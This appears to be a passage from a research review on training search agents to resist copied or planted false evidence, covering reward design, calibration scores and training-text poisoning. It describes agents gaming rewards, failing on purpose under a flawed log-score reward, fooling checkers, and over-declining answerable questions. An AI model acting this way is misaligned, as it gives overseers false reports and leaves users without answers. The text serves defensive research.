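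GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, can make the size of the penalty for wrong answers irrelevant. It subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts decline and four are wrong, declining gets +1.41 and a wrong answer gets −0.71, whether the penalty was 0.1 or 10. When Yang and colleagues used this method with a penalty of 0.1, agents were declining 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Leaving out the division fixed this.

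The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first three rows are from tests with eight rewrites of a false claim.

| Measure | Untrained | Rewarded for correct answers only | EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers reversed | 58.8% | 67.7% | 28.9% |
| Original evidence retrieved | 7.1% | 15.9% | 25.8% |
| Questions answered correctly | 5.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Declined when no evidence was available | 49.2% | 1.4% | 37.6% |

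This is a large improvement, but the trained agent still answered only one question in six correctly among the rewrites. It also declined 27.8% of questions when the evidence was available, so its decisions about when to decline were only slightly better than chance.

TrustRAG, a filter that groups similar passages and removes suspicious ones, needs no training and did better than EchoSpec against eight rewrites, cutting the share of reversed answers to 22.8%. With a single rewrite, the filter has little to group, and the share was 35.4%, compared with 14.3% for EchoSpec. Using both cut the share for eight rewrites to 12.8%, so the filter is worth keeping even when the agent is trained.

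The example searches mattered most. Eight rewrites reversed 69.4% of correct answers when the model was trained without them, and 47.2% when it was trained with them but without reinforcement learning. Removing the bonus for reaching the evidence made almost no difference, although the bonus helped somewhat when the small model had to produce its own examples.

None of the altered questions includes a second origin for the same claim, so an agent could do well in this training by distrusting all agreement between sources.

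### Rewarding independent sources

Zhao and colleagues reward source independence directly. They trained a small language model to check an answer in up to six steps, which include checking whether it cites a relevant page, whether it cites at least two sources, and whether those sources have separate origins. The answer's label, y, is the number of the step at which it fails, or 7 if it passes every step it reaches. Its reward is (y − 1)/6.

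They used this reward to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from fixed search results. A different model judged the answers to 512 questions, and the average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Much of the gain came from the model citing pages at all, because the number of answers without a valid citation fell from 186 to 20. Among the answers that reached the independence check, the failure rate fell only from 43% to 35%.

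Some of those failures were unavoidable. If all the pages that support a claim have one origin, no honest answer can score above label 3, a reward of 0.33, even if it tells the user about the shared origin. The agent can then score higher only by fooling the checker. Builders who use such a reward should compare each answer with the best one its pages allow. If five pages all rely on one interview, an answer that says so should get full marks.

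Rewards for agreement are even riskier. Bara notes that a scheme that rewards matching reports, regardless of why they match, can reward copying.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Neither of these rewards includes a stated probability, so neither can teach an agent to be 70% sure of 1931. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reward by Damani and colleagues that can. The agent gives an answer and its confidence q, and receives

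Y − (q − Y)²,

where Y is the usual reward of 1 or 0 for correctness and the squared error is the Brier score used in testing. Suppose the agent answers 1931 after reading copies of the engineer's report, which is right 70% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.49 if it states a confidence of 0.70 and 0.45 if it states 0.90. The score is "proper", which means that stating the true probability always earns the most.

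A proper score can still encourage deliberate errors when combined with a reward for correctness. Suppose the builder replaces the squared error with the logarithm of the probability given to what turned out to be true. On a question where the agent has a 50% chance of being right, an honest answer then earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the agent does better by failing on purpose. With the squared error, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average and the deliberate failure still earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploited flawed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

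Researchers have started training search agents to state their confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) extends Search-R1's training by making the agent state a confidence from 0 to 100. *DualStake* (2026) trains separate confidence scores for the evidence and the answer, and treats confidence as a bet that the agent wins if right and loses if wrong. A simple bet of this kind encourages overconfidence. At a 70% chance of being right, a stake of q earns 0.4q on average, so the best stake is the maximum, 1. *DualStake* caps the winnings, which limits the problem.

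None of this teaches an agent about copies unless the training questions contain them. If the most repeated answer is nearly always right in training, an agent can become well calibrated by trusting repetition.

### A proposed training procedure

The following procedure combines these methods. It is untested as a whole, and only some of its parts have direct evidence behind them.

1. Build closed worlds of invented places and events, with a private search index like the one used for testing. Make each origin wrong at a known rate. Yang and colleagues have shown that training with planted copies works.
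2. Vary the number of pages and the number of origins separately, so that five agreeing pages have one origin in some worlds and two or five in others. In about half of the worlds where pages agree, the agreement should be real corroboration. This is untested in a live search.
3. Begin with example searches that continue past the copies and reach the origins. EchoSpec depended on this step.
4. Ask for the probability that the claim is true, and subtract the squared error (q − Y)² from the reward. This is a standard way to train calibration, but its effect on copied evidence is untested.
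5. Give a small bonus for opening an origin, whether or not the final answer is right, and charge a small cost for each page. EchoSpec's results suggest that the bonus helps mainly when the example searches are weak.
6. Run the agent on matched worlds that differ only by an added copy or an added independent report, and penalise the wrong change in confidence. Huang and colleagues tested this with supplied transcripts but not with searches.
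7. Check that the wording of the answer matches the probability, as in the test for overcounting.

The squared error in step 4 already gives the agent a reason to look for independent evidence. If it reads only copies of the engineer's report, its expected penalty can't fall below 0.21, even if it finds a fourth copy. If it also finds the opening-day programme, which is right 90% of the time, the expected penalty falls to 0.08, averaged over cases where the programme agrees with the report and cases where it doesn't. Finding the programme therefore lowers the expected penalty by about 0.13, three times the reduction from correcting the agent's confidence from 0.90 to 0.70.

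The builder also knows the correct probability b for whatever the agent has read, and could use (q − b)² instead of the score based on the outcome. That signal is less noisy, but an agent could get a perfect score by reading one page, answering 0.70 and stopping. It is therefore better to add this signal to the outcome score than to replace the outcome score with it.

### How the training could fail

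The agent may learn to spot features that reveal a page as artificial instead of the signs of copying. Zhao and colleagues found this weakness in an early version of their data, where they had added documents to real search results. A simple rule based on date format, clean text and short length found 90.5% of the added documents and flagged no real ones. The rule found none of the added documents after the researchers matched each one to the format of its neighbours, placed it at random and added the same number to every set.

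An agent could also wrongly learn that the words "according to" mark a copy. The hotel might write "according to the newspaper", but a reporter with a new witness might write "according to a retired ferryman". In training, copies and original reports should use the phrase equally often. Some copies should credit no source, so that the agent has to compare pages or look for an older one. When Huang and colleagues tested their models with new phrasings, the error in responding to new observations was 0.09 for Qwen and 0.14 for Phi. The models had not just memorised sentences, but even the new phrasings stated the lineage openly.

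An agent may also learn to dismiss real agreement if every repeated claim in its training is a copy, because distrusting repetition is then always correct. Training on a balance of copied and independent claims removes that shortcut, but the builder should still track the agent's confidence in independent reports throughout training.

The third danger is an agent that mentions a shared origin but then ignores it, as some models did with papers from one clinical trial. Zhao and colleagues found a related gap in Qwen3-4B. In 74 of 256 runs, the model's reasoning included a plan to cite its sources, but only eight of those 74 answers contained a citation. The reward should therefore depend on the probability and the final answer. If the builder rewards the sentence "these pages share an origin", the agent may write it everywhere.

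### Written guidance from developers

Developers also train models to follow written principles. Anthropic, in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, tells Claude to use judgement about what it retrieves, for example by trusting an established programming tool but being sceptical of low-quality websites. OpenAI, in its Model Spec, tells models to treat instructions inside web pages and other tool results as information, not commands. These rules cover a source's reliability and its authority to give orders, but not the case where several respectable pages all rely on one report.

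### Copied claims in the training text

A model can absorb copied claims before it searches, because its training text comes largely from the web. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 facts, written in styles from news to forum posts. Some texts gave a plausible but false version of a fact, such as that Marseille is the capital of France.

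| Share of texts with the false version | Cases in which the model preferred it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55% |

The change often came suddenly after a long period with little effect. When all the texts were false, it became visible after about 1,000 training steps.

These texts covered only the chosen facts, so the same number of false statements would probably have less effect in an ordinary training set. Metales and colleagues point out that the experiment also did not compare copies with independent sources. But this kind of training teaches a model to predict the next word, and nothing in that task gives a copy less weight than an original. Developers can remove near-identical documents before training, though most rewritten copies will remain.

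This means a search agent's memory may not be independent of the pages it finds. If the model favours 1931 because its training text included the hotel's page and the travel blog, its starting confidence already reflects the engineer's recollection, and the agent will count that recollection again when it reads the newspaper article.
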